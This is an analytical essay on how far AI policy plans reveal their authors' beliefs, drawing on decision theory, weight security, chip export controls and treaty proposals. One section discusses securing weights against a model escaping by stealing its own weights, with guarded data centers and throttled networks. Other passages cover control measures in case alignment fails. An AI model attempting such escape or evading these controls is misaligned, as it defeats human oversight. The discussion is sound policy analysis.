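# How far AI strategy recommendations reveal the beliefs behind them

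## Beliefs, values and attitudes to risk behind a plan

A plan for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a published set of recommendations for handling the technology's development, along with any reasons its author gives. Governments, AI companies, research institutes and individual writers produce such plans, and their recommendations range from banning the most capable systems to building data centers faster. Two authors may recommend the same measure while disagreeing about nearly everything that led them to it, and others share a forecast but recommend opposite responses. So it is an open question how much a plan reveals about its author's beliefs, and answering it takes some decision theory (the study of how beliefs and preferences combine into choices) and some knowledge of AI policy.

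The plans share a few terms. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system's goals match what people want. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* for the view that this match, rather than intelligence itself, is the central challenge of advanced AI. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, a September 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball guessed that AI able to act on its own over long periods and keep learning from experience would first appear between 2029 and 2035, though he would not be at all surprised if it came much later.

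Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialized chips, used to train and run a model. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists growth in compute among the drivers of recent progress, along with better algorithms and larger datasets. This is one reason so many plans target chips and data centers.

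### Four inputs to a recommendation

Decision analysts break a choice into parts before judging it. In *Human Decision Making*, a chapter for the US National Academies, Baruch Fischhoff describes three: the available options, beliefs about how likely each option's consequences are, and values, meaning how attractive the chooser finds those consequences. A decision rule combines the three into a recommendation. For an AI plan, the relevant beliefs include those about when powerful systems will arrive, how hard they will be to align and whether rival countries would keep an agreement. The values concern which outcomes are good and for whom, such as whether people not yet born count as much as people alive now.

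The usual decision rule is to maximize expected utility: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products and pick the option with the highest sum. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, argues that this leaves out the person's attitude to risk. Her example is a choice between a dull, stable job, worth 4 on some scale of value, and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of an outcome worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, so the standard rule narrowly favors it.

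Buchak then calculates the start-up's expected value another way. The start-up guarantees at least 1. It adds 3 more with probability 0.8, another 2 with probability 0.3 and a last 1 with probability 0.01, so the total is again 4.01. But people may care about these improvements to different degrees. Someone cautious might weight each by the square of its probability, which shrinks the unlikely gains, and would value the start-up at only 3.10. Someone drawn to risk might use the square root and value it at 4.88. Both value the job at 4, so the cautious person chooses the job and the other chooses the start-up, even though they agree on every probability and on the value of every outcome.

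Philosophers disagree about whether attitudes to risk are a separate input to a plan, alongside beliefs and values. *What Is Risk Aversion* opposes theories like Buchak's and argues that attitudes to risk are not wholly distinct from a person's desires. On that view, a plan has fewer inputs, but the values among them are more complicated. This matters little to someone reading a plan, because how the author's caution is classified doesn't change how much a forecast reveals about it.

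The options are the easiest input to overlook. People choose only among the courses of action they can think of, as Fischhoff points out, and in politics they choose among those they think they can get. In late July 2026, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" (described in Internet Governance Project, 2026). The signatories accept that competition discourages any one company from slowing down, and ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate, common pace. An engineer could sign the letter and keep working at full speed without changing their forecast, because a joint slowdown and a slowdown by one company are different options.

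### A toy rule for pausing

A deliberately crude rule shows how the inputs interact. Suppose the only choice is whether to pause AI development or to proceed. Let p be the chance that proceeding ends in disaster. Let L be the loss that a pause would avert if the disaster was otherwise coming, and C the benefit that a pause would forgo if it was not. The rule is to pause if

p × L > (1 − p) × C.

The rule depends only on the ratio of L to C, and is equivalent to pausing if p is greater than 1 / (1 + L/C). The larger L is relative to C, the smaller the chance of disaster that justifies a pause. The three imaginary authors below all follow this rule.

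| Author | p | L/C | Left side divided by right side | Pauses if p is above | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1 | 18 | 2 | about 0.05 | Pause |
| Ben | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | about 0.33 | Pause |
| Mia | 0.1 | 5 | about 0.56 | about 0.17 | Proceed |

Ana and Ben both recommend a pause, and by the same margin. Ana thinks disaster is unlikely but enormously worse than delay, perhaps because she counts the harm to many future generations. Ben thinks disaster is as likely as not, but only twice as bad as delay. A reader who knows their recommendation and exactly what rule they used to reach it still cannot work out what either of them believes. Seeing their further choices may not reveal the difference either.

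Ana and Mia give the disaster the same probability, p, but recommend opposite things. This problem is easily confused with inferring a belief from a recommendation, but here the reader already knows what both believe about p. That belief alone does not determine a recommendation. The reader also needs to know the stakes, and the recommendation then follows.

People who share a forecast and agree on the stakes could still disagree because they have different attitudes to risk. Suppose, using Mia's numbers, that C is 1, L is 5, and a pause has a value of zero whether or not the danger was real. Proceeding then has a 10% chance of −5 and a 90% chance of +1. Its expected value is 0.4, so Mia proceeds. If she were as cautious as Buchak's risk-averse job-seeker, she would start from the worst case, −5, and add the improvement of 6 weighted by 0.9 squared, or 0.81. The result is −0.14, slightly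 worse than pausing, so she would recommend a pause with the same forecast and the same valuation of the outcomes.

Doctors have a rule of the same form. It comes from asking at what probability of disease one is indifferent between treating a patient and not treating, a question *The threshold model revisited* credits to Pauker and Kassirer. That probability is 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. If the benefit is nine times the harm, treatment makes sense above a 10% chance of disease.

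Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, tested whether people behave this way. They gave 41 respondents, all but two of them practicing physicians, written cases of leukemia and of pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. In the embolism cases, they held the chance of disease at 50% and varied the benefits and harms. Across the study, fewer respondents chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell, so the gap between Ana and Mia also appears in real people. The design favored this result, because the instructions told respondents the probability above which treatment was justified. Even so, a model that added respondents' anticipated regret and other intuitive reactions matched their decisions better than the published benefits and harms did alone. If physicians given the figures partly use their own weights, people who write AI plans,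 who have no agreed figures, surely do too.

The rule's terms are also harder to interpret in real plans. L depends on beliefs as well as values because it is the loss that a pause would *avert*. An author who expects a rival country to carry on regardless may put L near zero while fearing the disaster as much as anyone. And p can't be interpreted until the author defines disaster, since two authors who both write "10%" may be forecasting different events. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It adds that such an outcome need not mean extinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* takes a broader view and argues that humans could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

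### How this differs from underdetermination in science

Philosophers use the term "underdetermination" when evidence fits several incompatible explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* begins with a shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The shopper can't have bought six oranges, but may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Similarly, under the toy rule, a call for a pause rules out Mia's combination of chance and stakes, but not Ana's, Ben's or countless others.

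*Underdetermination in Science* gives three conditions for the general pattern. First, knowing all the evidence is not enough to know the explanation. Second, the evidence can be inferred from the explanation. Third, the rival explanations conflict, rather than describing the same thing in different notation. Ana and Ben's case meets all three, because the recommendation can be inferred from a full set of inputs, the inputs cannot be inferred from the recommendation, and p cannot be both 0.1 and 0.5.

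The classic discussions, though, are about testing beliefs against observations. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist writing in the early 20th century, observed that scientists always test a hypothesis together with assumptions about their instruments and much else, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of these is wrong, but not which. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, supposed that an unseen planet was responsible, and found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for Mercury's orbit, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, does not exist. W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge, arguing that any belief can survive any observation if one is willing to change enough other beliefs.

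Duhem and Quine asked what to believe about the world, whereas someone reading a plan asks what another person believes about it. Either question can be answered without answering the other. If new evidence fixed the chance of disaster at 30%, Ana and Ben would both have been wrong, but the reader still wouldn't know which of them had privately estimated 10%. If Ana announced her estimate, the reader would know what she believed, but nobody would know any more about the danger.

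The problem with plans is also much better supported than the claim that evidence always underdetermines scientific theory, because the example of Ana and Ben relies only on arithmetic. In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2003) disputes the claim about science, calling it little more than speculation built on a poor account of induction, and he may well be right.

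### Arguing against the wrong belief

Suppose a critic of pausing publishes a careful paper showing that the chance of disaster is only 10%. If the paper persuades Ben, he stops supporting a pause, because his threshold is 33%. Ana agrees with the paper but still supports a pause, because 10% was already her estimate. If the critic inferred from Ana's call for a pause that she must think disaster likely, the critic was arguing against a belief she doesn't hold.

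The difference is that Ben's high estimate is a crux for him, meaning a belief that would change his recommendation if it changed. Some positions rest on several beliefs, none of which is a crux by itself. The term "crux" comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which trains people who disagree to look for such beliefs together. As CFAR describes an ordinary argument, each side guesses how the other's beliefs fit together and argues against that guess, and each has a reason to hide how its own beliefs fit together. Published debate about AI has both features, and the opponent is seldom present to object that an argument is irrelevant.

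Critics of AI plans do make such guesses. *The Politics of Inevitability* (Schoemaker, 2026) ties the case for radical action on AI to a single contestable forecast. That description fits an author like Ben, but Ana could lower the probability in her forecast to about 5% and still recommend a pause.

The Internet Governance Project goes further and ties each policy to a story about AI. In its account, people who fear a superintelligence beyond human control want to slow down and cooperate globally, while people who see a race with China want to speed up. It therefore finds the AI companies and the US government incoherent for embracing both stories. In particular, it criticizes the wish to control the pace of AI through an international effort, which would need China, while denying China advanced chips. But a person can consistently think AI is very dangerous, prefer a joint slowdown, and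 want to stay ahead as long as no joint slowdown is on offer. The criticism is stronger as a point about consequences, since withholding chips may make a joint slowdown harder to get.

In 2024 Dean Ball opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, but he writes in the Hyperdimensional essay that he already suspected models would soon pose new biological and cybersecurity risks. It would have been natural, but wrong, to infer from his opposition that he thought the dangers imaginary. He lacked enough confidence in the timing and nature of the threat to support a law, and he wants more confidence before recommending a costly policy than before making a decision of his own, because regulation is hard to undo. A commenter replied that waiting through a critical window can also lock in a harmful path. A dislike of irreversible mistakes can therefore lead someone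 to support or oppose a law, depending on which mistake they think is harder to reverse.

Ball had also said in advance that models able to reflect, backtrack and catch their own errors would change his mind. When OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason in this way, he experimented with it for some weeks, decided that it was the breakthrough he had described, and later supported the successor bill, SB 53. The two bills were different, so the switch alone would not prove that his beliefs had changed. We can tell that they did only because he published the condition beforehand. He still opposes some stronger measures. In *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, the MIT professor Max Tegmark argued for banning the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and a consensus that it can be done safely, and Ball argued against the ban. It would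 be a mistake to infer from this that Ball thinks transformative AI is a distant fantasy, since his own guess for when it will arrive begins in 2029.

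## How different beliefs lead to compute governance and weight security

Ana and Ben reached the same recommendation from different estimates of the same two quantities. People who write real plans often reach the same recommendation while worrying about different threats. One wants to secure model weights against criminals, another against China, and a third against the model itself, which might try to escape. Supporters of compute governance, meaning the control or monitoring of chips and data centers, have equally varied concerns.

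### Five reasons to guard model weights

The usual scale for weight security comes from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research organization, which defines five security levels. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 kinds of attack, by attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, explains that SL1 stops amateurs, SL3 stops crime syndicates and insiders, and SL5 is for a company that a state's hackers have made their priority target. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at about SL3. Companies don't publish their levels, but the FAR.AI speaker guessed that most of the leading ones were only just reaching SL3.

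*Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that stolen weights could speed up cyberattacks or lead to new pandemics. The argument rests on four claims. First, some AI models can give serious help to a person planning such an attack. Second, a company can make its own service refuse to help, but it can't control a stolen copy. Third, criminals will be able to steal a copy unless security improves. Fourth, they can't download an equally capable model instead. The fourth claim is the weakest, because some developers publish their weights for anyone to use. If an equally capable model is published six months later, better security will have delayed criminals by six months. Someone can accept all four claims without expecting superintelligence or having an opinion about China. They can also believe that alignment works, since a model that does whatever its user wants would help a criminal too.

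*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) instead bases its case on Chinese espionage. It recommends securing AI labs and data centers so that the US keeps its advantage. This assumes that the US is ahead, that its lead is worth having, that China can steal it, and that most of it is in the weights. A later RAND report casts doubt on the last assumption. Much of what drives AI progress is know-how spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, which is far harder to contain than a set of files. A country could secure all its weights and still lose its lead because its engineers share what they know.

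Keeping out a state also takes more than keeping out a gang. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to do it without government help. So an author who argues from the national lead will probably want SL5 and some government involvement, whereas an author who is thinking only of criminals could be satisfied with much less. Neither has to believe that AI might escape human control. (Harris and Harris do devote part of their report to controlling AI, so they evidently have more than one worry.)

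Weight security can also be meant to stop a model from stealing its own weights. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which the US and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group forecasts AI progress and is led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes the scenario in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries let AI reach the level of top human geniuses, then hold it there for about ten years while those AIs work on alignment. Nobody can be sure that these AIs are aligned, so they are confined to guarded data centers. Guards search people for USB drives, and the network is so slow that a model would need decades to send out its own weights. For illustration, a 10-terabyte file takes about 25 years to send at 100,000 bits per second, roughly twice the speed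 of an old dial-up modem.

People who want weight security to keep an AI from escaping have to think that the AI might try to leave, that recalling it would be very hard, and that it isn't yet clever enough to get past the guards and the slow network. Alexander accepts that these measures wouldn't hold a true superintelligence. The argument doesn't depend on human thieves or rival countries, so it would apply just as well under a single world government.

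Weight security may also keep a later halt possible. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. They want governments to act before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe, because a ban on training would not stop people from running a model that already exists. Once such a model existed, governments would also have to control inference, the running of trained models, and they would have to do so everywhere if thieves had spread copies.

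Scher and colleagues use this as a reason to halt early, not to guard weights. But someone who expects a halt to come late can use the same reasoning to argue for guarding weights. That person has to believe that governments will eventually want to stop and could enforce a halt if the dangerous models stayed in known places, but needn't believe that the US should stay ahead in the meantime.

The last reason to secure weights is to protect property. A company that wants to sell access to a model has to keep the weights to itself. American politicians make a similar case for protecting chips. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, a press release from March 2026, the chair of the Select Committee on China says a chip-tracking bill will "make it harder to steal from us and protect American jobs and industry". Someone who thinks talk of superintelligence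 is nonsense can still make this argument for securing weights. But the argument supports only limited security, because a company that counts only its own losses will stop spending when another dollar of security saves it less than a dollar, even if a theft could do far more harm to everyone else.

### Four uses for control over chips

Chips appeal to anyone who wants to influence AI development, for whatever reason, because training a leading model takes thousands of them and only a few companies make them.

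The US has tried for years to limit China's access to Nvidia's chips because it doesn't want the Chinese military to benefit from them, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Someone who supports export controls for this reason has to believe that the chips would make a military difference and that China can't soon make or smuggle enough of them. They don't have to believe that AI endangers the people who build it.

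Congress was close to tightening these controls in early December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass*, describes three bills:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
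- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make chips, and give allied countries 150 days to bring their own rules into line.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips or monitor inventories of them.

None of the three measures was law yet. House and Senate leaders had agreed to include them in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them for the first time on December 3. Faisal calls his approval the last one the measures needed.

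Scher and colleagues want to control chips for the opposite purpose, to make an agreement *with* China enforceable. Their draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The ban is strict enough to forbid repeating some training runs whose results are already public. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24.

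To enforce the limits, governments would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and check what they are all used for. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Because better algorithms could make up for less compute, the proposed treaty would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

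Scher and colleagues recommend a treaty between the US and China but assume the two countries won't trust each other. They expect each country to suspect the other of hiding chips, so they reject a system in which countries volunteer their chips for monitoring. To recommend the treaty, they have to believe that inspectors could catch cheating in time, that leaders could come to fear superintelligence enough to sign, and that dangerous AI will continue to need a lot of chips.

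People don't have to think disaster is likely to support a halt. Scher and colleagues doubt that developers will solve alignment in time, but they say that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate governments. As far as the likelihood of disaster goes, both Ana and Ben could sign. Scher and colleagues add that others might support a halt for reasons unrelated to misaligned AI, such as mass unemployment or people misusing AI.

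Governments can also use compute to decide which AI developers to regulate at home. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that developers above certain compute thresholds might have to assess risks, get approval in advance, report how they use their data centers and pass a check before release. Someone who supports these rules has to believe that compute is a reasonable guide to danger, at least for a while, but doesn't need a view about who should win a race with China.

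How long a compute threshold remains useful depends on how quickly algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 100 in about 4.2 years. A developer could then use 10^22 FLOP, the level at which their proposed treaty starts monitoring, to get what had taken 10^24, the level at which it bans training. This is manageable for a domestic regulator who expects to lower the threshold regularly, but not for a treaty meant to last decades, which is one reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research.

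Belfield also uses compute as the basis for an international inspection agency and for an agreement that would build on existing export controls to keep advanced chips from spreading. So one author can have several of these purposes.

The fourth use is deterrence. If a country outside their treaty tried to build superintelligence, Scher and colleagues would have its members begin with diplomacy and sanctions and, if necessary, go on to disrupt the project by other means. Rivals without any treaty could make the same threat against each other. Let B be the time the offender needs to finish, D the time others need to notice, and R the time they need to respond. The threat can prevent the project only if

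D + R < B.

Monitoring chips makes D shorter. Scher and colleagues admit that B may be short too if many chips remain. Destroying the chips and the factories could lengthen B to a decade or more, but would sacrifice the benefits of existing AI. A supporter of deterrence has to believe that governments would carry out the threat and that rivals would expect them to. It doesn't matter whether those governments fear a misaligned superintelligence or one that faithfully serves a rival.

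### Plans A to D and the effects of security and export controls

Some measures help with one of these purposes and get in the way of another. Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the research center Constellation, tried to work out which are worth supporting regardless, in a guest post for the AI Futures Project that appeared before *AI 2040*. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, uses the group's names for four ways of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can:

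- **Plan A:** the US and China agree to slow down, and each can verify that the other is keeping to the agreement.
- **Plan B:** there is no strong agreement. The US government builds a lead of at least a year, sabotages projects that won't cooperate, including Chinese ones, and then spends the lead on alignment research done largely by AI.
- **Plan C:** companies are in charge, and those in front are somewhat worried about alignment. They gather as much compute as they can, in the hope of having time for alignment later.
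- **Plan D:** companies race, the one in front isn't worried about alignment, and a handful of its employees work on the problem anyway.

Marsh thinks Plan A is by far the safest, followed by B, but that C or D is most likely to happen and A least likely. He is most confident about measures that keep an agreement possible, including a congressional committee on AGI, a chip registry, and a prepared method for converting data centers so that they can run approved models but can't train new ones. He thinks these would do little harm under any of the four plans.

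He is much less sure about SL5 data centers, although he believes they would massively reduce the risk of theft. His first concern is that they would make it harder for outsiders to see what a company is doing. If a company or government could keep its work completely secret, it might automate AI research and advance very quickly before anyone else noticed. His second concern is that good security makes racing more worthwhile. If a rival will have a copy of your model within weeks, being first gains you only those weeks, so there is less reason to spend billions on it.

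This argument is somewhat uncomfortable, because a spy who steals a model learns what it can do while the public doesn't, and the spy now has the model. It also doesn't affect the argument from criminals. Still, Marsh fears both theft and misaligned AI and remains undecided about strong security, so neither fear is enough to predict someone's position on it. The choice is also becoming a practical one, since RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a detailed design for SL5 facilities that run trained models.

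Marsh sees a similar difficulty with export controls. They deny China compute, which would be useful under Plan B if AGI arrives soon. But Plan A requires knowing where all the chips are, and export controls make that harder by encouraging smuggling. They also encourage China to develop its own chip industry, which makes later controls less effective. He is somewhat more hopeful about controls on chipmaking machines, and would consider allowing more exports of chips with built-in verification mechanisms.

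The effect on negotiations is the hardest part to judge. Controls make racing more attractive to the US and less attractive to China. If the US wants a deal and China is reluctant, this could persuade China to negotiate. If both already want a deal, it could tempt the US to race instead.

Export controls can make a deal between the US and China possible or prevent one, depending on how much each country values racing. In a made-up example, a deal on equal terms is worth 50 to each country. If racing is worth 30 to the US and 55 to China, China refuses the deal. Export controls that move 10 points from China to the US change the values of racing to 40 and 45, so both countries prefer the deal. But if racing were worth 45 to the US and 30 to China, both would prefer the deal without controls. The same controls would then raise the value of racing to the US to 55, and the US would refuse the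 deal.

In the second case, China could try to win the US back with better terms. Racing is now worth 55 to the US and 20 to China, so both would still prefer a deal worth 60 to the US and 40 to China. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* gives reasons to doubt that they could agree on one. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment, while the concessions that *AI 2040* makes to China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are likely to be unacceptable in Washington. If he is right, there is little room to change the terms, and it matters a great deal which case we are in.

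There is some reason to think it is the second. In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project finds it plausible that China would agree to a deal, partly because China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. But export controls may be part of the reason it is losing. China's objections to the bills in July, reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026), are weak evidence because a government would object to losing chips whether or not it wanted a deal.

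Marsh says he is very uncertain whether export controls are good or bad, and that opinions within the AI Futures Project vary. People there have worked together on scenarios in which superintelligence could come soon and alignment is difficult, so different beliefs about bargaining are a likely cause of the split. Different timelines could also be a cause, because export controls do the most good if AGI arrives before China has built up its own chip industry.

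Marsh's own indecision is better evidence that beliefs about bargaining can determine which policy someone recommends. Even with his views on timelines and alignment, he can't say whether export controls would help, because that depends on how much each country would want a deal. Two people who shared all his other views but were confident in different answers to that question could recommend opposite policies.

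### When supporters of "compute governance" want different things

People with different beliefs may all recommend "compute governance" but mean different measures by it, in which case there is less agreement to explain than there seems to be. To find out, we have to say exactly what each measure would do. The table compares what two kinds of supporter would want from three measures.

| Measure | To hold China back | To verify a treaty with China |
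|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Records chips that China has or might get | Records every country's chips, including American ones and those already sold |
| Export ban | Applies to China | Applies to countries outside the treaty, so not to China |
| Location checks on exported chips | Show whether a chip has been smuggled | Show where some chips are, but not what they are doing |

People with different beliefs can agree on a chip registry at first. Marsh describes it as a database of the location and owner of every AI chip above some level of performance. He thinks the US could start by itself, using its intelligence agencies abroad and its existing legal powers to demand information at home. Someone who wants to catch smugglers and someone who wants a treaty could both support this. They could probably also agree to leave out ordinary computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance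 State* (2026), which defends the rules in *AI 2040*, points out that an H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper phone or laptop doesn't contain one. The largest successful training run on scattered hardware has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of the leading models.

They would disagree about the next stage, in which the US compares its registry with a Chinese one. Supporters of a treaty would see this comparison as the purpose of having a registry. Someone who sees China mainly as an adversary would see it as telling China where America's data centers are. A supporter of deterrence might want the locations of China's data centers as a list of targets.

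Supporters of compute governance would also disagree about how complete a chip registry has to be. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, whatever their share of the total. Someone who only wants to slow China down can tolerate many more missing chips than either group.

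Supporters of export controls disagree about which countries to restrict. Scher and colleagues would restrict countries that refuse to join a coalition led by the US and China, while the AI Overwatch Act would cut off China. Two people who both say they support export controls could therefore disagree about whether to block a shipment of Blackwell chips to Shanghai.

Location checks win more genuine agreement, because people with different aims support the same bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's press release presents the Chip Security Act as a way to deny computing power to adversaries. The CAIS Action Fund, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *The Chip Security Act*, its piece on the bill, that the checks would let American companies export more. It says that officials who can't tell where chips end up must either restrict sales broadly, which sends buyers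 to Chinese suppliers, or approve sales and accept smuggling. Nvidia, which wants to keep selling chips abroad, has begun requiring some foreign customers to install its own tracking software, according to Faisal. A law can require location checks without settling whether the purpose is to sell fewer chips or more.

Even so, different versions of the bill have had different requirements. A version from August 2025 (House Rules Committee, 2025) required a chip to have a mechanism for location verification before export. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), counts periodic audits at the customer's site as a sufficient mechanism. The Commerce Department would choose among the options. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that the text doesn't require the audits to be unannounced,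 so a smuggler could move chips before the auditors arrive. The objection seems sound, and it matters most to anyone who hopes to build a treaty on the same system, because the party with something to hide might then be a government.

The bill would be a poor foundation for a treaty in other ways too. It covers exported chips, but China would want to know about chips in the US. It also gives nobody a way to stop forbidden training because, as the CAIS Action Fund stresses, it does not require kill switches or any mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area. A chip's location would not show whether it was training a new model or running an old one. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need regular physical access to find that out, since an owner whose chips are hidden can decline to install the monitoring software.

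People who want the same treaty can disagree about compute governance too. In *AI 2040*, governments let the number of chips grow inside monitored data centers and try to slow algorithmic progress. One commenter on the announcement prefers "Plan A*", which would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. The commenter thinks this would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Both plans could use the same inspectors and registry, but supporters of the first would build data centers that supporters of the second want to prevent.

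The same difficulty arises with weight security. Inspectors have to learn enough to verify a treaty without learning enough to copy a model, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this conflict between transparency and security among the main challenges of checking AI agreements. Harris and Harris want to protect American data centers from China. The data centers in *AI 2040* are also heavily guarded, but the United States and China send auditors to inspect each other's. Supporters of either plan could pay for the same walls, guards and slow network, but they would disagree about whether to let Chinese inspectors in.

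## Recommendations chosen because they suit rival forecasts

Most supporters of chip registries and guarded data centers came to the idea separately, each with a different danger in mind. In 2025 several people with opposed forecasts met to identify what they disagreed about, and ended up publishing a list of policies they all supported.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to transform society as electricity and the internet did, and objected to treating it as a potential superintelligence. At a two-day workshop in July, members of both groups looked for strongly held disagreements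 about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, then drafted a joint statement, and the other five revised it until they were satisfied it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

Their long-term forecasts are far apart. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and cheaper. Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival was 2030, meaning he thought it equally likely to arrive before or after then. Lifland's median was 2035 and Larsen's was 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date, but they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

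The signatories nevertheless endorsed several policies together:

- Fund research on alignment, and develop ways of controlling AI that work even if alignment fails.
- Keep current AIs from running critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, on their own.
- Require the leading developers to disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors test their models, and protect whistleblowers.
- Build enough technical expertise in government to follow what the industry is doing.
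- Encourage AI to spread through the economy, within reason.
- Watch for rapid gains in AI capabilities that a company is keeping secret.

People with rival forecasts can both recommend alignment research for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor see alignment as one helpful defense among several. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, accepts that other controls can work on weaker systems but expects them to fail as AIs become more and more superhuman. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists six claims that the group rejects, including the idea that control is enough. If a funder asked both sides how to divide a safety budget, they would probably give different answers.

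Their reasons also affect how long they would keep a policy. Although *AI 2027* expresses the most worry about AI taking over, it adds in a note on critical systems that it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AIs, once someone has rigorously shown that those AIs are aligned or adequately controlled.

The signatories all give the same reason for auditing and disclosure, which is to make development safer. They also ask governments to look out for a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI that improves AI produces very rapid progress. *AI 2027* predicts such an explosion, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles such as a lack of real-world data to hold it back. All the signatories think openness would be useful even if no explosion came.

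Some of this agreement reflects similar forecasts for the next few years rather than policies that suit rival forecasts. Everyone who signed thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that if it did arrive within a decade, the world would not be normal. They mostly disagree about whether it will arrive that soon, so we should expect them to agree on policies for the years before it could.

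### What has happened to the forecasts since

When they signed, the *AI 2027* authors had been moving their forecasts later. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI had been 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's had both been 2031.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts have since changed direction and moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives new dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual work, which is close to strong AGI, moved about a year and a half earlier. They made these changes mainly because AI had become able to complete longer coding tasks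 sooner than they expected.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly again. It estimated that events were moving at about 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. It also clarified that its forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they are not quite comparable with the earlier ones, and a government slowdown would not prove them wrong.

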